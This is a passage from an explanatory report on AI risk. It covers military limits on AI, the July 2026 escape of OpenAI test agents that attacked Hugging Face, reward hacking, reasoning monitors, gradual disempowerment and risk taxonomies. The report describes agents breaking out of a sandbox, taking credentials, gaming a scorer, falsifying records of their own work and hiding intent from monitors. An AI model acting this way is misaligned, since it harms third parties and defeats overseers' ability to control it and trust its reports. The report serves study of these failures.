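The government also said it did not want to use AI in the ways Anthropic refused to allow. The website of the radio station WFMD quoted the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could impose the limits than about what the military should do.

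Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It gave different reasons for its two restrictions. It held that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and kill targets by itself, an objection that better technology could remove. It opposed mass domestic surveillance because AI makes possible what "existing law was not written to address", a problem that better technology makes worse. An agency may lawfully hold millions of records about people but never have had enough analysts to read them, and AI could read them all. The shortage of analysts has limited surveillance much as the need for willing soldiers has limited coups.

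A company's refusal is therefore a little like a soldier's, and the government can easily replace the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto. Competition between suppliers protects the government from depending on one company, but it also weakens any company that tries to restrain the government. If only one company could supply the technology, its refusal would have far more effect, and leaving the decision to its executives would be much harder to justify.

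OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the department, published its principles in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these limits are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic refused to drop. How much they restrain the military depends on how the contracts define the prohibited uses and who checks compliance. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked February memorandum to his staff.

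Neither side's position gives the public much protection. A company can change its terms, as Anthropic did when it dropped most of its restrictions, and voters cannot remove its executives. The government's promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and the government may interpret that law in secret when the work is classified. Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and every president, and OpenAI says it favours legislation on the riskiest military uses. Leaving the decision to Congress is better in principle, but to enforce its limits Congress would need a way to find out how the military actually uses AI.

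### Safeguards that work against each other

Michael's memorandum described Claude as a black box under a hostile party's control that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". This is the government's version of Davidson and colleagues' worry about secret loyalties. Lin found nothing to support the accusation against Anthropic, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully understand. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The general worry is reasonable even if the accusation was not, because a company that can train a model to refuse unlawful surveillance can also train it to serve the company's own interests.

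The same difficulty affects other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Danger it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few vetted users get the most capable models | Use by criminals and terrorists | Exclusive access for those users |
| Developers release their models openly | Exclusive access | Misuse that nobody can reverse |
| A developer trains its models to refuse some orders | Loyalty to one political or military leader | The developer's power over its customers |
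| The government decides what models may do | The power of private companies | Control of AI by whoever runs the government |

Central control of AI makes mistakes and misuse easier to prevent, because a single licensed laboratory is easier to guard than 50 and has no rival to race against. But a person who gained control of that laboratory would face no competitor with similar AI, and outsiders would have little to compare its conduct with. Pope Leo's warning that power in a few hands tends to evade oversight also applies to people with good intentions.

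Some arrangements reduce this conflict by separating access from authority. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the US General Services Administration to supply the government version of Claude to all three branches of the federal government. Courts and legislators can better check the executive's claims when they have the same AI, and sharing a model among a few institutions carries less risk of misuse than releasing it to everyone. Developers could also publish the rules their models follow and let inspectors from several independent bodies look for hidden rules. Requiring more people to agree slows decisions, which soldiers will dislike in a crisis, but it would restore some of the protection people had when rulers depended on them.

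The White House accord could be a step towards outside checks. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from gaining access to systems "in unexpected ways". A model that carries out its owner's unlawful order is doing what the owner expects, so an auditor trying to prevent a coup would also have to examine who can give a model orders and who can stop them.

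## Loss of control: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though no person had told them to. The attack was an example of sudden loss of control. It is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators all published accounts.

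### The test and the attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the full safeguards it applies to its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

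The first signs of trouble came in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Agents began leaving notes for one another on a software service they shared, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. When the same service broke down in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know about the notes, and their repairs unintentionally erased them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

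OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The next evening an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 of them were exchanging messages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most on 11 July. They entered its internal systems, took credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face later concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

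Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and locked the agents out on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff used an open model instead, which is a practical argument for open models that the debate over concentrated power seldom includes.

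OpenAI learned of its involvement almost a week after the lockout. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and the next day they connected the activity with Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

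### What the agents were after

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why the agents behaved as they did. In this section, "motive" means the aim that an agent wrote down in its intermediate reasoning and then acted on, with no claim about whether the agent has feelings.

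Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a general way to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. They had read a published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. So instead of simply handing the codes in, they put most of their effort into finding out how the scorer worked and how to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of this effort, and that the agents carried it out mainly to learn about the scorer and less to steal answers.

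They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wrote about getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wrote about finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Roughly 60 were mainly after the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. The difference is small in practice, because an agent could search the same private files for either purpose, and both were cheating.

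The agents had also misunderstood their situation. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the codes, so they could have received full marks on the first night, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

Most agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, but proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. A few refused, and one blocked a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

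About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The trials were small, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automatic scorer and very rarely about fooling people. The result is still worrying because human investigators rely on the same records.

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, could remove confidential details from the report, and did not let the investigators query the main model. The investigators took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of the material. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but wrote that they could not rule them out. The broad course of events is well supported because the messages survive, but the percentages for motives are much less certain.

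### How a stand-in for the goal rewards cheating

As in Wiener's bottle factory, the reward in training is often a stand-in for the real goal. A company may want an agent that repairs software well, but people can't judge thousands of repairs an hour, so the company rewards something a computer can check, such as whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including ways of passing the tests without repairing anything. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an old example that OpenAI cites, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

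Suppose a developer trains two versions of an agent to repair 100 programs and gives a point for every program that passes its tests. Both versions can properly repair 60 of the programs. On the other 40, the honest version stops and reports that it is stuck. The cheating version alters the tests, and 30 of the programs then pass. The table shows the points each version earns under three sets of rules.

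| Rules | Honest version | Cheating version |
|---|---|---|
| One point for passing the tests | 60 | 90 |
| The same, plus half a point for stopping and reporting | 80 | 90 |
| The same, and the developer catches half of the successful cheats and gives them nothing | 80 | 75 |

Under the first rules, the cheating version gets 50% more reward than the honest one, although it repairs no more, so training would favour it. Rewarding the agent for stopping narrows the gap, but the honest version gets more reward only when the developer also catches enough of the cheating.

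The outcome depends on the agent's skill as well as on the rules. If the cheating version succeeded in altering the tests only five times, it would earn 65 points under the second set of rules, and the honest version would score higher. Rules that work for one generation of agents can therefore fail for a more skilled one.

Rewarding agents for stopping also creates a new problem, because an agent with less than an even chance of repairing a program would now score higher on average by giving up at once. The developer has to reserve the half point for impossible tasks, and therefore has to know which tasks are impossible. OpenAI says it is now training models with graders that reward them for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

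The company found that something like the first row had happened in training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this. In ExploitGym, the model then faced many tasks it could not do honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

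The comparison with the table is not exact, because the agents in July were taking a test and their extra work could not raise their scores. Training seems to have left the model with a general habit of looking for ways around a grader, which persisted even where it earned nothing. This is harder for a developer to fix than a badly designed reward, because correcting the reward in one test would not remove the habit.

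### Why OpenAI could not read the behaviour in the model

OpenAI chose the training tasks and the rewards, but an algorithm set the weights, so no engineer could have searched them for a rule about attacking other companies. If a bank uses an ordinary program to refuse loans to anyone who earns less than £20,000, an auditor can read that condition in one line of code. A neural network that makes the same decision has no such line, and the weights that produce the decision also contribute to many others.

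Developers therefore learn what a model does mostly by trying it out, and trials can miss rare behaviour. If an agent starts a forbidden exchange of messages once in every 10,000 runs, a developer who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the company then launches 30,000 agents, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will do it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in July, and once one had left a message, the others only had to find it to join the exchange.

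Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network. They can identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and check a pattern by strengthening it and seeing how the output changes. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answers about almost anything. In 2025, they traced how another model added two numbers. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, which was not the one it had used. Olah's evidence of internal states that work like fear also comes from this kind of research.

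These results are about parts of a model. In 2026 researchers still cannot list all of a model's goals from its weights, or use the weights to prove that it will never attack another company. An interpretability team might find a pattern linked to cheating and watch for it, but its absence would not show that the model was honest, since the model could cheat in a way the team had not identified.

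In practice, developers rely more on the reasoning that models write out before they act. In July, this reasoning was very informative because the agents openly described their cheating in it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring software, which reads such reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests. The estimate is probably somewhat too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make the monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour.

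Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only while the model writes down the relevant parts, such as an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model that states this intention is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Developers could also accidentally undermine the method by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may learn to stop mentioning it while continuing to cheat.

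Opacity also makes it hard to find causes afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would fix the cause, and that it accepts a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI believes the forbidden messages began because it had trained agents to cooperate on other tasks, where cooperation was allowed. That is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so no outsider has confirmed it.

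### Pauses, other incidents and a lawsuit

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold eight days later, when OpenAI published its full account.

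A second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains them without internet access. During the pause, it had other agents attack its research systems, and they found flaws in almost every service that still offered limited internet access, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. In November, it confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

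Other companies' models were involved in similar incidents. In August, Meta became the third big developer in two weeks, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that one of its models had hacked another company, in Meta's case during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit with Google's Gemini agents, but does not make clear what part people played. The article also cites a Reuters report from late November that Meta's agent Muse had read employees' private messages on Signal, an encrypted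 messaging app. Meta called these isolated incidents. The cases range from a break-in to an invasion of privacy, and they cannot show whose agents are safest, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more to report.

In September, US senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions about the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK pointed out, this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

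### An early loss of control or a security failure

The attack was a loss of control in the broad sense, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It had told them to use only the specified flaws, but they did not follow that instruction for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them. The attack was not what the *International AI Safety Report* calls a loss of control scenario, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control. It could still shut down the tests, and it began to do so on the day it noticed the activity.

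The attack can be read as mainly a failure of ordinary security. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are long-standing ones, such as isolating systems that run code and monitoring credentials, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. OpenAI's own findings give this reading considerable support. Its sandbox had flaws, its monitors were not running and its staff had overlooked warnings. In a later test, adding the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it.

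Cotra takes the other view. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses, and said it might be the last one we get. The agents' conduct supports this reading more than the damage does. Hundreds of agents took part in something that many of them recognised as wrong. They divided the work among themselves and took risks with their own tasks to help the group. Agents found new ways to communicate within days of OpenAI repairing the shared service in early July.

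The two readings are compatible, because serious harm requires both a leaky sandbox and agents inclined to leave it. The security reading is weakest where it suggests that people had the attack under control. They did contain it, but they may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended them unexpectedly. Activity had therefore fallen steeply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and OpenAI did not discover the attack for another week.

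Later incidents are better evidence than the July attack alone of whether the problem is mainly security. If it is, escapes should become rarer as companies repair their systems, but if more capable agents keep finding new flaws, escapes should continue. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, which supports the second prediction, though it is only one case. Detection took minutes rather than weeks, but according to California's complaint, the training run then continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's rule is now that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants software to shut such runs down without waiting for staff.

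## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a rogue system

OpenAI's agents broke rules that people had given them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose control of their societies even if every AI system does what its owner asks. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with an imaginary hammer factory, whose owner can buy AI agents to run the business side and robots that make hammers far faster than people. If a rival buys them first, the owner has to buy them too or close. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* reports that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein thinks a gradual loss of control is more likely than machines suddenly turning on people.

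### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the question of why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is easier to overlook: institutions need people to do the work. A government that wants a strong economy has to keep its workers healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. No modern society has ever existed without this dependence, so it is hard to judge how much it protects us. The argument then runs as follows:

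1. Institutions serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human labour, participation and consent.
2. AI learns to do more of what people contribute, at lower cost, so institutions need people less.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back. A company whose managers check every decision loses customers to one that lets AI decide.
4. Institutions increasingly follow other incentives, such as growth or security, even where these harm people.
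5. As people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to correct the others.
6. Eventually people cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and they have no realistic way back.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough, since we depend on power stations but can still vote to replace them.

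### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so people provide most of the work and most of the demand. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they earn a living from it, and their customers pay with money from their own jobs. If AI does the work, the money now paid in wages may go to the owners of the machines instead, as in the wage model. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may also stop choosing suppliers and investments, because AI systems make these decisions faster than anyone can check. Some of the damage comes before AI takes over a job. Students who expect AI to take over translation won't train as translators, and in ten years employers will have few human translators to hire.

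Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment need not become absolute, even when almost all work is automated. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which labour income collapses only if the tasks that still need people disappear faster than other changes raise the earnings from those that remain.

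Culture has had a different limit, which is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, share and respond to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, which did little harm. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Nobody had designed it to spread, but users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in another company's model.

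States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they also need taxpayers. AI could reduce all three needs, even if nobody plans a coup. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis live fairly comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

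Norway is a counterexample, as *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out, because it is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A state's source of income therefore influences but doesn't determine how it treats its citizens, and institutions that predate the money may survive it.

### How a loss in one place speeds losses elsewhere

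Suppose most hammer factories in a region replace their staff with machines. The owners get richer and spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that makes those limits look old-fashioned. The government now gets most of its taxes from these owners, so it loosens the rules, and other industries automate too. The tobacco industry spent money in a similar way for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

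Attempts to stop this can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the state can threaten to withhold the money. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what citizens read. Giving citizens more direct votes would limit the officials, but it would make the state more vulnerable to whoever or whatever shapes public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process, though they do not conclude that such remedies are useless.

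Researchers disagree about where the process would start. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy first, while *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point, because people form the values they use to govern everything else through culture. It cites the political effects of social media algorithms as evidence, though the size of those effects is disputed. The order matters because, if culture comes first, voters may no longer want to limit AI by the time they start losing their jobs.

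Sharma and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, before they compete with AI alone. If the humans on these teams leave value judgments to the AI and still win business because they work faster, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that the people doing it don't hold.

Three of the four worries thus become parts of one process. Wealth and power move to those who own or direct AI, people become less likely to object as human values erode, and the resulting loss of control makes both changes harder to reverse. Each can also occur alone, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole process.

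### The production web and the point of no return

Critch and Russell tell a story in which people lose control without any single system going rogue. Companies adopt software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. A version for engineers learns to upgrade the software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people, and companies that insist on human staff go out of business. Life improves in almost every country at first, because goods are cheap and most people who lose their jobs get generous payments.

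Automated companies then start to prefer one another as trading partners because they negotiate fastest. Firms in materials, construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually, the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch and Russell's story, the turning point comes after the web has formed, and the characters find it hard to perceive. Reversal becomes hard once people depend on the web for food and electricity but it no longer depends on them as workers or customers. Before that point, a shutdown would reduce profits and convenience. Afterwards, even the best case in the story means decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

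The closed loop is also the least certain part of the story. If people still ran one industry that the others depended on, such as chip-making, they could halt the rest. To close the loop, machines would have to build, repair and supply one another across whole industries, and in 2026 they are far from doing so.

A loss of skill could make reversal hard much earlier. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a formal model in which delegating work to AI can improve results in the short term but worsen them later. The model has two stable outcomes, and the one people reach depends on where they start. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegates a skill to AI for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it.

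This result comes from assuming that people relearn in proportion to what they still know. If a skill halves every year that nobody practises it, about a thousandth remains after ten years. If it then grows by 5% a year, full recovery takes about 142 years. Real societies can also relearn from books, retired experts or other countries, which would make recovery much faster. *The enrichment paradox* acknowledges that current evidence supports its rates of decay but not its thresholds.

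### Whether bias belongs in the process

Critch and Russell introduce the production web with "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", their story of the program that predicts arrests. In it, part of humanity becomes unfairly disempowered, economically and legally. Critch and Russell then claim that the same could happen to all of humanity.

In both stories, people shut out of work by software have less money and fewer connections, so employers and politicians have less reason to listen to them, which makes further exclusion easier. Bias could therefore determine who loses influence first. It could also delay the response, because people with more influence may not notice a problem that hasn't reached them. If banks' software refuses loans across one poor district, the shops there may close years before anyone elsewhere sees a pattern.

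Bias can speed up gradual disempowerment and make it more unequal, but the process doesn't require bias. Software that treated every group exactly alike could still replace people in all of them. An audit that found equal rejection rates wouldn't show whether anyone still needs the applicants. Bias can also do harm without disempowerment, in a society where people are firmly in charge.

### Owners, voters and AI advisers

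Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised detailed objections in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, notes he called very rough. He argued that people will still own capital when wages disappear. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. In his view, as long as people have the money, they can also decide which films and books are worth making. He accepted that a small fraction of people might own much of this capital.

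One reply is that owners would have more to lose than they do now if the state stopped enforcing their property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go on working, but a person who lives on dividends in a fully automated economy has nothing to fall back on. People can also keep legal control after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. However, the king's predecessors noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. If legal owners and rulers resist as fiercely as those kings did, the change will not be quiet or gradual.

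Davidson's objection about advisers is harder to answer. If developers solve alignment, a president or chief executive could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI where current policy is leading, and it would warn them. Davidson doubts that the leading states and companies would compete until they had all lost power, because there are only a few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests.

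Such advisers would help only if people wanted to hear the truth. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them. In his best version of the argument he was criticising, Davidson imagined people choosing AI systems that play down the danger and dismissing those who use more honest ones. A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* recognised.

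Davidson also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. This is a fair point about the quality of decisions, but it doesn't address what happens if the AI is wrong about what people want and they can no longer overrule it.

### Misalignment or concentrated power under another name

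Davidson's broadest objection is that the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or power concentration among people. He guessed that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Much of this disagreement is about whom an AI system is aligned with. A tax authority's AI might serve the authority's targets, which outlast any minister and may differ from what taxpayers want. The system is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its developer or owner intends. If "aligned" means serving humanity as a whole, it isn't, and gradual disempowerment is then a kind of misalignment. The minister could still order a change in the system's goals, but would first have to notice the problem.

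Davidson's case is persuasive against the claim that literally everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for anyone outside the small group at the top. He accepted that market competition and cultural change could disempower most people even if no one set out to seize power, and that this mechanism differs from a coup. It also needs a different remedy, because a law against coups would not stop a thousand companies from each making a legal decision to automate.

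He also thought people could wait and respond as problems emerged, since a gradual process gives them time to understand it. They would have less time in a sudden takeover. But the gradual process could weaken the unions, courts and elections through which people would respond, so the best time to act may come before the evidence is complete.

### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers while technology transforms their society. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička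 also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and China's political controls differ greatly from American conditions. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

This is a serious gap in the original argument, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look unlikely. It is less clear whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may remove that need. Jedlička notes that the professionals whose jobs are now at risk are better placed to organise than many earlier workers. But their bargaining power will fall once their employers can replace them. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the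 strongest economies may be those where people have given up the most control.

### What researchers could measure

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure who decides. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the question. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

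The table applies this to an invented town council that decides by majority vote.

| Who decides | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Of these, with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five councillors | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three councillors, after the town abolishes two seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three councillors and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, and the third shows what they call AI enfranchisement. Humans still have a majority in the third row, but they can outvote the AI systems only if all three humans agree. The last row shows an example of the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. The size and number of minimal coalitions would be the same under a human dictator, so researchers also need to record who is in the coalition.

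A third mechanism, agenda control, is harder to detect. If an AI system narrows 40 possible sites for a new school to three and councillors vote on those three, counting votes won't reveal the system's influence. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. Few overrides could mean that the AI is usually right or that people have stopped checking. To find out which, an organisation could insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its staff catch.

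For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular content people still create. They also suggest tracking AI's role in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power. Labour's share of income is a less reliable sign of disempowerment by itself. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in 12 industrialised economies this share is above the level that would maximise wages, so wages could rise as the share falls, though that would not rule out relative disempowerment.

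The most direct test is whether people could take the work back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this regularly and keep the expertise they would need, and *The enrichment paradox* proposes "fire drills" in which people work without AI. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots spend more time flying manually. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year and record how many cases its staff handle and how many mistakes they make. If they do badly, experienced colleagues can retrain them, but recovery would be much harder once those colleagues have retired.

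## How formal taxonomies classify the four risks

In public discussion, "loss of control" can describe a state that slowly stops needing its citizens or a group of AI agents that breaks into another company's computers. The two have different causes and need different remedies. Researchers build risk taxonomies, which sort risks by a stated rule, partly to separate such cases. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often use one name for different risks, or different names for the same risk. Its example is privacy, which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

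### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, most of whom work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected existing taxonomies and sorted their contents into one database. Their literature search found 17,288 articles. They screened these using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising articles first, and they stopped after 7,945, when relevant articles no longer appeared. They read 91 in full and kept 43. By December 2025, they had added 31 more documents suggested by experts. The database has grown from about 770 risks from 43 documents in August 2024 to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

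Some of these documents sorted risks by cause and others by the kind of harm, so Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies. Their Causal Taxonomy, which they adapted from one that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, has three variables:

- Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent is whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
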